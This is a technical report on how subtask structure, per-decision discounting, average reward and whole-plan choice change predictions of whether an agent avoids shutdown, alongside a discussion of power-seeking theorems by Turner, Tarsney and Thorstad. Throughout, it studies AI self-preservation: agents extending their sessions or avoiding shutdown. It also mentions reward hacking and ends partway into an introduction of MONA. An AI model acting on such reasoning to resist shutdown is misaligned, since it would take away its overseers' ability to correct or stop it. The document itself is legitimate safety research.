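Agents often divide work between an orchestrator, a model that splits up a job, and workers, models that each do one part. The orchestrator's choices are then options, and how the workers behave within them depends on what "optimal" means for a worker. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two meanings. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the division into subtasks allows. A recursively optimal policy does each subtask in the way that is best for that subtask alone, given how its own subtasks are done.

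In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of −1. The first subtask is to leave the left room, and the second is to reach the goal, which is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. A robot that optimizes only the first subtask goes to the nearest door, which from some cells is the lower one. A hierarchically optimal robot always takes the upper door.

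The two meanings coincide if the designer gives the robot a reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one, but this requires knowing the value of each door in advance. Dietterich still prefers recursive optimality, because the solution to a subtask that ignores its context can be reused elsewhere. In practice, he gives a subtask a reward of 0 for ending in one of its goal states and a large fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

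A worker that is shut down halfway through its subtask has ended somewhere other than its goal. (Dietterich doesn't discuss shutdown, and this application is original to this report.) If the penalty for that is 100 and each step carries a penalty of 1, a recursively optimal worker would take nearly a hundred extra steps to extend its session and finish. It would do so whatever the overall goal, even though about a quarter of overall goals favour accepting shutdown in the shutdown example with γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1. A hierarchically optimal system would accept shutdown in those cases if its division into subtasks allowed it.

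In other cases, recursive optimality makes avoidance less likely. Suppose the worker will finish its subtask at half past eleven and the session closes at noon. The three alternatives beyond noon matter to the whole job but not to the worker's subtask, so the worker has no reason to extend the session. Only the orchestrator has a reason to extend it, and it can do so only if that is one of its options. In a hierarchically optimal system, the worker would extend the session itself if its subtask allowed this and the overall goal favoured it.

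Real workers probably fall between the two, depending on how developers train them. A worker that gets credit only for finishing its part is closer to recursive optimality, while one that gets credit for the whole job is closer to hierarchical optimality. HiPER trains a single model both to choose subgoals and to carry them out. When a subgoal ends, the credit for the last action includes the estimated value of everything that comes after, much as if the robot knew the value of each door. The part of the agent that carries out subgoals therefore has the same reason as the part that chooses them to keep later subgoals within reach.

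## Discounting each subtask instead of each unit of time

Choosing long subtasks doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon in the standard options model. *Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan et al., 2019) illustrates this with an agent that can go to a nearby goal with a small reward or a distant goal with a larger one. If the rewards are, for example, 7 and 10, and γ = 0.99 per step, the agent goes to the distant goal only if it is at most 35 steps further away than the near one. Turning each trip into a single subtask doesn't change this, because the model still multiplies the value of the goal by γ once for every step of the trip.

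A larger γ helps only if the distances are short enough. If someone redraws the map so that both distances double, the gap between them doubles too, and with enough stretching, an agent with any γ below 1 will choose the smaller, nearer reward. (The paper describes the stretching as adding the same number of steps to both distances, but that would leave the comparison unchanged.) Harutyunyan and colleagues want an agent that chooses between whole trips to consistently prefer the larger reward, since the length of a basic step was "a somewhat arbitrary choice anyway".

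### Three discounts instead of one

They replace γ with three numbers:

- γ_r applies to rewards that the agent collects while a subtask is running, once per step.
- γ_p applies to everything after the subtask, once for each step the subtask lasted.
- γ_d applies to everything after the subtask, once per decision. It can depend on the state where the subtask ends.

The value of what follows an n-step subtask is therefore multiplied by γ_d × γ_p^n. The standard model sets γ_r and γ_p to the same number and γ_d to 1, which is per-time discounting. Setting γ_p to 1 and γ_d below 1 gives per-decision discounting. With γ_d = 0.9, the distant goal is worth 9 and the near one 6.3, whether the longer trip takes 20 steps or 2,000. Wen and colleagues' scheme for language agents has the same structure, with no discount inside a tool call and a discount between calls.

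The paper's equivalence theorem shows that this is still a form of per-step discounting, but with a discount that varies. For any fixed way of choosing subtasks, the three discounts give the same values as an ordinary options model in which the discount on each step is

γ_p × [1 − β(1 − γ_d)],

where β is the probability that the subtask ends on that step. If γ_p = 1, γ_d = 0.9 and a subtask always ends on its hundredth step, the first 99 steps have a discount factor of 1 and the last has 0.9. If a subtask has an even chance of ending on some step, that step has a discount factor of 0.95. The equivalent model also has slightly lower ending probabilities, so its subtasks last longer, and its rewards differ unless γ_r equals γ_p. The theorem requires every subtask to end within some maximum number of steps. If γ_p is 1, every subtask must also have some chance of ending in a state where γ_d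 is below 1.

Per-decision discounting can make the power-seeking theorems easier to apply. (This point and the calculations about shutdown and the two goals in the rest of this section are original to this report.) If γ_p is 1, γ_d is the same everywhere, and the agent collects no rewards during subtasks, then each subtask is a single action in an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ_d. Turner and colleagues' results that hold at every γ require the timing of two sets of futures to match. When each token is a step, commands of different lengths break that match. If each command is one subtask, only the number of decisions has to match.

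### Bias and the experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues measure their method's bias against an agent that discounts everything by γ_r. They prove that the bias disappears if γ_d, for each subtask and each pair of start and end states, equals the transition's discounted weight under γ_r divided by its weight under γ_p. For a subtask that always takes n steps, this means γ_d = (γ_r/γ_p)^n. With γ_r = 0.99, γ_p = 1 and 100 steps, γ_d has to be about 0.37, which is the discount that the method had removed. An unbiased agent is therefore as short-sighted as the γ_r agent, and any gain in foresight counts as bias under this measure.

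A single γ_d can be unbiased if all subtasks take equally long. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026), for example, agents repeat each chosen action k times, so a discount of γ per decision equals γ^(1/k) per step. In its experiments, a lower γ with more repetition consistently beat a high γ without repetition when both had the same time horizon. Per-time and per-decision discounting make different predictions only when subtasks vary in length.

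Variable durations also make the standard model harder to learn, because the agent has to estimate the average of γ^n over trips of random length. Setting γ_p = 1 removes this source of error. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the effect in the four-room grid, with subtasks that led to hallways but took a random move half of the time. The planner estimated each subtask's outcome from a limited number of sample trips. Over 100 runs, raising an already fairly high γ_p towards 1 improved the plans, but by less when the planner had more samples. At low values of γ_p, bias was the main source of error.

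A second experiment used grids of increasing size with rewards of 1 and 2, and evaluated the resulting plans with a discount factor of 1 − 10^−8, which is almost no discounting. With γ_p below 1 and γ_d = 1, the plans got worse as the grid grew. With γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1, they were equally good at every size, even though the planner had only two sample trips for each subtask and starting state.

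In the last experiment, the agent learned by trial and error on a chain of states, with one large reward in one direction and smaller rewards with a larger total in the other. When the rewards had no noise, agents with γ_p above γ_r quickly found the better direction, even at very low values of γ_r. With noise, intermediate values of γ_r and high values of γ_p gave the best results. The paper reports these results with γ_d = 1 because γ_d made no qualitative difference. The experiment therefore supports weakening the discount on elapsed time, but it is not evidence for adding a discount on each decision.

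### A long detour that counts as one decision

In the shutdown example, suppose that avoiding shutdown takes m extra decisions and D extra units of time, and that k alternatives lie beyond it. The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal becomes

γ_d^m × γ_p^D × k/(k + 1).

With three alternatives and a detour of 100 time units, discounting at 0.99 per time unit gives a probability of about 0.27, as before. If the agent instead discounts at 0.99 per decision and the detour is one extra subtask, the probability is 0.7425.

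Adding subtasks to the basic actions can now change optimal values, which it never did under per-time discounting. An agent with only basic actions needs 100 decisions for the detour, so per-decision discounting also gives 0.27. Adding one subtask that covers the whole detour raises the figure to 0.7425. Adding subtasks that go straight to each alternative raises it to 0.75, because avoiding shutdown then takes no extra decisions. A designer might add such subtasks just to help with ordinary work.

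The formula also assumes that the agent keeps making decisions at the same rate in every final state, including shutdown, but an agent that is switched off makes no decisions. Suppose we treat shutdown as one endless subtask and discount rewards inside subtasks at γ_r = 0.99 per time unit. A shutdown reward of U per time unit then adds up to 100U. In the best alternative, with a reward of M per time unit, the agent keeps choosing subtasks of 100 time units. Each subtask is worth about 63M, and with a discount of 0.99 per decision they add up to about 6,340M. Avoiding shutdown is then optimal for all but about one in a million goals. The equivalence theorem does not cover endless subtasks, so the modeller has to decide how to count the time after shutdown, and the prediction depends heavily on that choice.

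### When the agent divides its plan differently

With a discount of 0.9 per subtask, the distant goal is worth 9 and the near goal 6.3 if each trip is a single subtask. If the agent splits the longer trip into five subtasks, the distant goal is worth 10 × 0.9^5, or about 5.9, so the agent prefers the near goal. With four subtasks, the distant goal is worth about 6.6 and the agent still prefers it. The route, travel time and rewards are the same in all three cases.

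Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found that a small training penalty can change how long a language agent's subgoals last. With a discount factor of 0.9 per subgoal, longer subgoals would also lengthen the agent's horizon, from about 10 turns if each subgoal lasted one turn to about 40 if each lasted four.

An agent can also change how it divides a trip into subtasks partway through. Suppose it plans the trip to the distant goal as one subtask and sets off. Halfway there, it reconsiders and divides the rest of the trip into five subtasks, while the near goal is still one subtask away. It turns back, since the near goal's discounted value is now 6.3 and the distant goal's is 5.9. If it then plans the longer trip as one subtask again, it turns round again, and it could keep doing this without ever reaching either goal.

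Economists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. Under the definition in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026), time consistency requires a policy that is optimal at the start to remain optimal at every later decision point. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. It credits Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) with the result that geometric discounting, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, is the only time-consistent discounting that depends only on the delay.

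Without the restriction to discounts that depend only on the delay, a time-consistent discount need not be geometric. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a more general discount rule is time-consistent exactly when the agent's later weights are its original weights for the same dates, all multiplied by one number. For example, an agent is time-consistent if it gives full weight to every reward before a fixed date and none to later rewards.

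Their theorem covers weights that depend on dates. Per-decision weights also depend on the route, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the same reasoning does. If the agent keeps its original division, completing a subtask removes one factor of 0.9 from the weight of everything still ahead on its plan, so its preferences don't change. Redividing the longer trip lowers the distant goal's weight from 0.9 to 0.59 and leaves the near goal's weight at 0.9. The inconsistency therefore comes from the redivision, not from per-decision discounting itself. Per-time geometric discounting avoids it because γ^100 is the same however the hundred steps are divided.

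*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent whose discount factor changes over time. The agent can take a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start its discount factor is 0.95, so the later reward has the higher discounted value (about 90 against 86). One step later the factor drops to 0.75, and the earlier reward has the higher value (56 against 46). Replanning in smaller pieces has much the same effect as this drop.

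Time-inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any time and collect a reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. An agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.9 stops after two moves and collects 3/4.

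But Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent loses little if its weights change only slightly over time. In the shutdown example with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, redividing the detour from one subtask into five lowers the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal from 0.7425 to 0.713, so only about 3% of random goals lead to a reversal. With a factor of 0.9, the probability falls from 0.675 to 0.443, and nearly a quarter of goals lead to a reversal.

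An agent could avoid reversals by recording its original division and sticking to it. Moghimi and colleagues do something comparable for discounts that aren't geometric. Their agent's policy depends on how much time has passed, which lets it keep to its original objective, and it outperformed an earlier method that ignored elapsed time. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that expects to change its mind may instead find it worth giving up some reward to commit itself in advance. An agent that now favours avoiding shutdown, but expects to later consider the detour too long, would have a reason to extend its session immediately.

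### Reward per unit of time

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, apply the average-reward criterion to subtasks. Their agent doesn't discount, and it measures its average reward, or reward rate, per time step rather than per decision. To evaluate a subtask, it adds the subtask's reward to the value of the state where the subtask ends, then subtracts the best achievable reward rate multiplied by the subtask's expected length. The subtracted amount is what the agent could have earned in that time at the best rate. It is the same in total for five subtasks of 20 steps as for one of 100, so the way the agent divides its plan doesn't matter.

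The length of the trip still affects which goal the agent should choose. Suppose the agent returns to its starting point immediately after each goal. If the trips take 50 and 60 steps, the near goal gives 7/50, or 0.14 per step, and the distant one gives 10/60, or about 0.17. If the longer trip takes 100 steps, the distant goal gives only 0.10 per step, and the agent should choose the near one.

If the task ends when the agent reaches a goal, this approach cannot rank plans, because a single reward averaged over infinite time is zero for every plan. Harutyunyan and colleagues give this as a reason to keep discounting. The shutdown example avoids the problem because its final states give reward at every step, so the probability stays at 0.75, the same as at γ = 1, however the agent divides the detour into steps.

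Wan and colleagues prove that their learning algorithms find the best reward rate under a unichain assumption, which means that any fixed policy eventually settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. Four permanent final states violate this assumption. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relaxes it, but still requires the agent to be able to travel between all the states that matter in the long run. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves the first bounds on how fast such methods learn, again under unichain assumptions. The mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k updates. None of these guarantees covers an agent that could be shut down permanently.

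Comparisons based on average reward can cover a temporary shutdown. Suppose shutdown lasts eight hours, after which someone restarts the agent, and preventing it takes one hour without reward and leaves the agent in the same position. Let r be the best long-run reward per hour and u the reward per hour while the agent is off. Relative to earning r every hour, accepting shutdown is worth 8u − 8r and preventing it is worth −r, so prevention is better whenever u is less than seven eighths of r. The answer is the same whether the hour of prevention is one subtask or sixty.

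Wan and colleagues tested their method in a version of the four-room grid where the agent repeatedly travels from a start cell to a goal. The shortest route takes 16 steps, so the best possible reward rate is 0.0625 per step. As in Sutton and colleagues' planning example, hallway subtasks helped when added to single moves but were not enough on their own. Wan and colleagues also extended the interruption theorem to reward rates, so such an agent can still do better by abandoning a long subtask when a shutdown notice arrives.

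### A fixed cost for each decision

An agent's objective can also depend on how many decisions it makes without discounting each decision. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, keep the ordinary discount per step and subtract a fixed deliberation cost, η, from the agent's reward each time it switches to a new subtask. They assume that choosing a subtask takes computation and that carrying it out takes almost none. For a subtask that continues after each step with probability κ, the average deliberation cost per step is η(1 − γκ). With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.02 for a subtask that always ends after one step and about 0.002 for one that continues 90% of the time.

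Harb and colleagues used this cost to train agents that learn their own subtasks on four Atari games. Without it, the agents soon ended every subtask after a single step. In the maze-like game Amidar, adding the cost made subtasks last much longer and end mainly at intersections, where the agent has a choice of paths. Agents trained with the cost outscored the agent trained without it at all nine cost settings in both Amidar and Breakout and at eight of nine in Hero, but at only one of nine in Asterix. Each score is an average of only five runs.

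A deliberation cost of η per decision also makes the prediction depend on how the agent divides its plan, but its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Without time discounting, the distant goal in five subtasks is worth 10 − 5η and the near one is worth 7 − η, so the agent prefers the near goal only if η is above 0.75. If the rewards were 1,000 and 700, η would have to be above 75. With a discount of 0.9 per decision, the agent prefers the near goal at any reward scale.

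For shutdown, suppose each final state gives its reward once and the agent doesn't discount. If avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's total reward by a, then avoiding it is optimal when M − a is greater than U, where M is the best alternative's reward and U is the reward for shutdown. With three alternatives, the probability of this is 3/4 − a + a⁴/4 for a between 0 and 1. The table applies each rule to the detour of 100 time units. In the average-reward column, the final states give their reward at every step. The two discounted columns are the same whether final states give their reward once or at every step, provided the agent decides equally often in every final state.

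| Extra subtasks in the detour | 0.99 per time unit | 0.99 per decision | Cost of 0.01 per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.7425 | 0.740 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.713 | 0.700 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.275 | 0.613 | 0.550 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.75 |

A deliberation cost also makes an agent slower to change course. In Harb and colleagues' method, training makes an agent more likely to drop its current subtask only when the alternatives are better by more than η. If a shutdown notice arrives during a subtask that would run until the session closes, responding incurs the cost η. This has little effect at η = 0.01, but at η = 0.25 the share of goals for which the agent would interrupt the subtask and avoid shutdown falls from 75% to about 50%. The same cost discourages the agent from interrupting a subtask that extends the session automatically, even when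 shutdown would better serve its goal.

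## Choosing a whole plan at once

An agent can also make a single decision among complete plans. Developers often train language models this way when the task is to answer one question. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SeeUPO* that sequence-level training treats a complete response as one action. If the task needs only one response, it becomes a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward before the episode ends.

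If an agent chooses a whole plan in one decision, a discount per decision would multiply the value of every plan by the same number and leave the plans' ranking unchanged. Whether a plan takes a minute or a year would therefore affect its rank only if duration is part of the plan's value.

### Counting outcomes and counting plans

In the shutdown example, the agent compares shutdown with three alternatives that it would reach Δ steps later. Suppose it chooses a complete plan at the start, and that there are five plans for reaching each alternative but only one for accepting shutdown. (The calculations in this section about shutdown, the hub and drafting plans are again original to this report.)

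If rewards attach to outcomes, the five plans that lead to the same alternative to shutdown are equally good. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for 3/4 of random goals. If rewards attach to individual plans, each of the 16 plans is equally likely to be the best, and 15 of them avoid shutdown, so the fraction is 15/16. If rewards attach to outcomes but a plan's value is multiplied by γ for each step it takes, the fraction is γ^Δ × 3/4, the same as for an agent that chooses every step separately.

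| What the rewards attach to | Probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal | With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Individual plans | 15/16 | 0.9375 |
| Outcomes, discounted for duration | γ^Δ × 3/4 | 0.7425 |
| Individual plans, discounted for duration | γ^Δ × 15/16 | 0.928 |

The row that applies depends on how the agent got its goal. If a developer rewards results, counting outcomes makes more sense. If a grader scores written plans before anyone carries them out, it may well prefer one of two plans that would have the same result, so it is natural to count plans.

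Counting plans has the same weakness as counting texts in the token model, because five plans might be five wordings of one idea. If each alternative had a hundred wordings, the figure would be 300/301. If instead the only change were that "accept the shutdown" had fifteen wordings, the figure would fall to 1/2. Nobody would expect an agent's attitude to shutdown to depend on the number of wordings, except perhaps if its goal was about wording.

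### A plan that cannot react

In the shutdown example, the agent knows in advance what each action will do, so it loses nothing by fixing all its actions at the start. This changes when the agent will learn something on the way.

Suppose one route gives a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Another leads to a hub with two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other with none. A fair coin flip determines which exit has the reward, and the agent sees the result when it reaches the hub. An agent that chooses again at the hub will always take the rewarded exit, so it expects 1 from the hub route and goes there. An agent that has to commit in advance to a fixed sequence of actions, such as "go to the hub, then left", expects only 0.5 from the hub route and takes the guaranteed 0.6.

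The hub is valuable because the agent can still take either exit once it knows which one it prefers. For any sure payment between 0.5 and 1, the two agents choose differently, even though they have the same goals and surroundings.

A plan with branches restores the value of the hub. "Go to the hub, then take the left exit on heads and the right exit on tails" is still a single choice at the start, and it is worth 1. An agent following this plan behaves as it would if it chose again at the hub, provided its preferences are time-consistent, so that it still wants to follow the plan when it gets there.

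Branching plans quickly become too numerous to list. With one coin, there are four rules for choosing an exit, two of which ignore the coin. If the agent sees ten coins before choosing, there are 2^1024 rules. In practice, an agent would write down a short rule or decide on arrival.

The same difference affects how an agent responds to a shutdown notice. Suppose the office agent plans its day at nine o'clock, and there is a 10% chance that it will later receive notice that its session closes at noon. Without a notice, the session stays open. Extending the session loses 0.05 in work, and being able to continue after noon is worth 0.3. Always extending the session would gain 0.03 on average and lose 0.05, so an agent with a fixed plan doesn't extend it. Extending only after a notice gains 0.025 on average after subtracting the lost work, so an agent that can make its plan conditional does that.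 If continuing were worth 0.6, even the agent with a fixed plan would extend its session every day, including the nine days out of ten when nobody intended to close it.

If a branching plan is written down, the people who supervise the agent can read what the agent intends to do about a notice before one arrives. An agent that decides turn by turn has no comparable plan for them to read.

### Scoring a whole attempt is different from choosing one

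Even when developers give one score to a whole attempt, the model still writes each tool call after reading the reply to the previous one. Training therefore selects a way of responding to replies, which amounts to a branching plan rather than a fixed sequence. But nothing new arrives from outside while the model writes a single response, so treating that response as a fixed sequence loses nothing.

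Learning to use the hub can still be difficult with whole-attempt scoring. Many training methods compare each attempt's total reward with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose half of a group take the sure route and the other half go to the hub, where they pick exits blindly because the model hasn't yet learned to read the coin. The sure route earns a reward of 0.6 and the hub attempts average 0.5, so the group average is 0.55. Because the hub attempts average less than the group, training discourages going there. The hub earns more on average than the sure route only once the model picks the right exit more than 60% of the time, and by then the model may hardly ever visit the hub.

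Hu and colleagues point out that the group average estimates the value of the starting point, but a decision later in the attempt should be compared with the value of the situation in which the agent made it. They show that mainstream methods of this kind are not guaranteed to converge to the best policy when a task takes several turns. Their method treats each turn as if a separate agent took it and updates the last turn first. In the hub example, it would first improve the model's choice of exit, then train the decision to go to the hub against that improved choice.

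In tests on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two benchmarks of tool use over several turns, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 60.8% on average, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over the same model trained with other methods. Updating the last turn first also worked better than other orders. The results suggest that an agent trained over whole attempts can fall well short of the best branching plan, though neither benchmark tests whether agents keep outcomes open.

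### Agents that do not choose the best plan

The probabilities so far assume that the agent picks the best plan available. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem instead requires that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another, which they call retargetability, and that the second set is large enough in a particular sense.

A is the smaller set and B the larger. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each turn A into part of B, leave the menu as a whole unchanged, and don't disturb the other copies. For any goal, at least n/(n + 1) of its permutations then make the agent at least as likely to choose from B as from A. In the shutdown example, swapping shutdown with each of the three alternatives gives three copies and a minimum share of 3/4. If the outcomes are individual plans, there are 15 copies and the minimum share is 15/16.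 The theorem allows both versions because an outcome can be a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of an object.

The result covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected values of the options. This includes agents that pick the best option, pick the worst, pick better options with higher probability, or accept anything good enough. In the simplified Pac-Man game, suppose death, a cherry and an apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 certainly survives under two of the six orders and has an even chance of surviving under the other four. It never favours death, but the claim that most goals favour survival rests largely on ties here.

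The theorem also covers an agent that draws several options at random and keeps the best. A language agent might do something similar by drafting several plans, in which case the number of plans matters even if its goal concerns only outcomes. Suppose each draft is equally likely to be any of the 16 plans, and the agent chooses the draft with the best outcome.

| Number of drafts | Probability of avoiding shutdown |
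|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.930 |
| 10 | 0.877 |
| 50 | 0.760 |

An agent that drafts only a few plans usually avoids shutdown because its drafts rarely include a plan that accepts it. As the number of drafts grows, the agent considers every outcome, and the probability that it avoids shutdown approaches 3/4. A real model would not draft all plans equally often, so the result would depend on which plans it tends to draft rather than on how many plans lead to each outcome.

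Discounting for duration breaks the symmetry that the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli describe an option by how much discounted time it spends in each state. With γ = 0.99, accepting shutdown puts a weight of 99 on the shutdown state, while an alternative one step later puts 98.01 on its final state and 0.99 on the state in between. No relabelling of the states turns one set of weights into the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. The 0.7425 figure still holds for uniform random rewards, but the result for a particular set of rewards can be very different. If the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996, and the state in between gives none, shutdown is optimal in all 24 ways of assigning them, because a one-step delay loses more reward than a better outcome can add.

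The paper's clearest example of how the unit of choice matters comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every action except down leads to death. If rewards attach to the first action, the permutation count is four to one in favour of death. If rewards attach to where the player ends up, most goals are best served by staying alive, and therefore by going down. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if they can be redirected only between immediate actions rather than between final outcomes.

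They then look at a long plan, judged only by the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room, with different items, scores and surroundings, so leaving is the better choice under most goals. This holds for a planner that can reach any of those screens, but not for DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, which never learns to leave the room in this game, whatever the reward for doing so. They conjecture that better training methods will be more retargetable because they can reach more outcomes. If so, an agent could show no tendency to seek power at the level of whole plans because it isn't yet capable of long ones.

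### Tarsney on power in decision trees

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) asks how much of the argument still holds without rewards at every step. He uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes, and only these outcomes have value. A strategy is a branching plan that specifies what the agent will do at every point where it might have to choose. Each strategy gives a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Tarsney defines an agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

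He then considers an agent with random goals. Every permutation of its values has to be equally likely, no pattern of values can be ruled out, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. He proves four positive results for an agent choosing between two situations:

- If one situation offers every lottery that the other does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
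- If one situation extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it.
- If one situation would contain the other's lotteries after a relabelling of outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other.
- If, after the relabelling, it extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it.

Survival fits the first two results fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. Information fits too, because an agent that has learned something can still act as if it hadn't. This is close to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never harms an agent that maximises expected value. The theorem assumes that the agent can respond to the information, which a fixed plan prevents.

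Tarsney's main negative result is that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with random goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that likes nine outcomes equally and hates one has a 100% chance of getting an outcome it likes in the first situation and about 92% in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has about an 11% chance of getting it in the first situation and 25% in the second. The two agents would choose different situations, so no single ranking of the situations by power predicts both choices.

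The hub example also illustrates the negative result. Suppose the sure route leads to outcome S, and the hub's two exits lead to outcomes X and Y, with a coin flip deciding which exit leads to which. An agent that chooses at the hub can pick either X or Y, so it prefers the hub for at least two thirds of random goals, counting ties as half. An agent with a fixed plan gets an even chance of X or Y if it goes to the hub. If it values two of the three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, chosen at random, it prefers the sure route two thirds of the time. If it values one at 1 and the other two at 0, it prefers the hub two thirds of the time. With uniform random values, it prefers each route half of the time. Without the later choice, the agent's preference can't be predicted unless someone knows what kind of goal it has.

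Smaller steps alone do not affect Tarsney's results. If the agent makes two choices in a row instead of one, learns nothing in between and can reach the same outcomes, the set of lotteries is the same, and there is no discount to convert. A single choice among complete plans does affect the results, because each plan leads to a single lottery with no choices left, and no certain outcome gives more power than any other on Tarsney's measure. POWER is also the same for every final state in the shutdown example, at 1/2. An agent that picks a plan avoids shutdown for three quarters of random goals, but its choice would not count as seeking power on either measure.

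Tarsney expects his results to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer such a position unless reaching it means giving up a lot or the alternatives are already very good. He thinks the results may be relatively uninformative about a world where many agents compete and seeking power is risky. He also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

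### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems do not support the conclusion people draw from them. Showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem about shutdown shows only that most goals favour keeping options open.

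Tarsney's result on near-absolute power is probably the best reply. An agent that could gain the power to obtain almost any outcome with near certainty would have a strong reason to do so, whatever its other goals, unless that had serious drawbacks. But Tarsney notes that power in his sense isn't always gained at someone else's expense. If everyone ordering a pizza would defer to anyone who made a suggestion, each of them would have absolute power over the toppings. The reply also depends on the agent having the opportunity to gain such power, which no theorem establishes. None of these points depends on the size of the agent's decisions.

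Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but with the simple psychology of a reinforcement learner, which attaches rewards to states. Turner and Tadepalli's later results require neither rewards at individual steps nor optimal choice, and Tarsney's require only values for final outcomes, though his agents do maximise expected value. The objection is therefore weaker against a theory in which agents choose whole plans than against one in which they choose individual steps. Thorstad replies that Turner and Tadepalli's extension of their results to advanced agents with internal goals is speculation, as they say themselves.

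Another objection is that the theorems don't account for what designers will do. Thorstad's example is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources from regions it values less to regions it values more. They conclude that humans would fare badly, but a designer could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then bring resources to it. One reply is that designers make mistakes. Thorstad accepts this in his 2026 paper, but finds that the known cases fall far short of what the argument needs. For example, one agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He also reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do if it could act, but he is right that the theorems don't supply the missing argument.

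Krakovna and Kramár's proof about goals that fit the training rewards is a more direct reply, though it too needs a way to weight goals. Tarsney replies that the exact probability hardly matters, because even odds that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. His argument is persuasive only if random goals are a reasonable starting point for real systems, which Thorstad disputes.

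Thorstad's example of the old lady depends on how one counts choices. If someone could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her, three of the four acts are wrong, but this doesn't make a person with ordinary morals likely to choose one of them. Counting ten ways to mug her as separate acts would make twelve of thirteen wrong without putting her in more danger. Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it, so aversions would not change which choice is more likely. That answers the objection for an unknown agent, but not for one that developers have trained to have moral scruples.

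Thorstad's Dreamland is a network of harmless states that can outnumber the alternatives. It is mainly a problem about counting outcomes, and it arises whether agents choose single steps or whole plans. It also affects Tarsney's theory, where a large enough Dreamland would offer a wider range of lotteries. If rewards attach to plans, a designer could get the same effect without building Dreamland. Fifteen differently worded plans for accepting shutdown would balance the fifteen plans for avoiding it, and with sixteen, most goals would favor accepting it. Counting outcomes instead of plans removes this problem but not Dreamland itself, because Dreamland's states are different places that an agent might care about.

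## Training an agent to look only one step ahead

In the shutdown example, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 0.75 × γ^Δ, where Δ is the number of extra steps the agent needs to reach the alternatives. If developers set γ to 0, the agent gains nothing from a detour of one or more extra steps, but it also has no reason to do useful work that is rewarded only later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the agent short-sighted without losing the useful work.

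Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. One of their experiments contains something very like a shutdown choice, though they didn't set out to study power-seeking.

### Immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement

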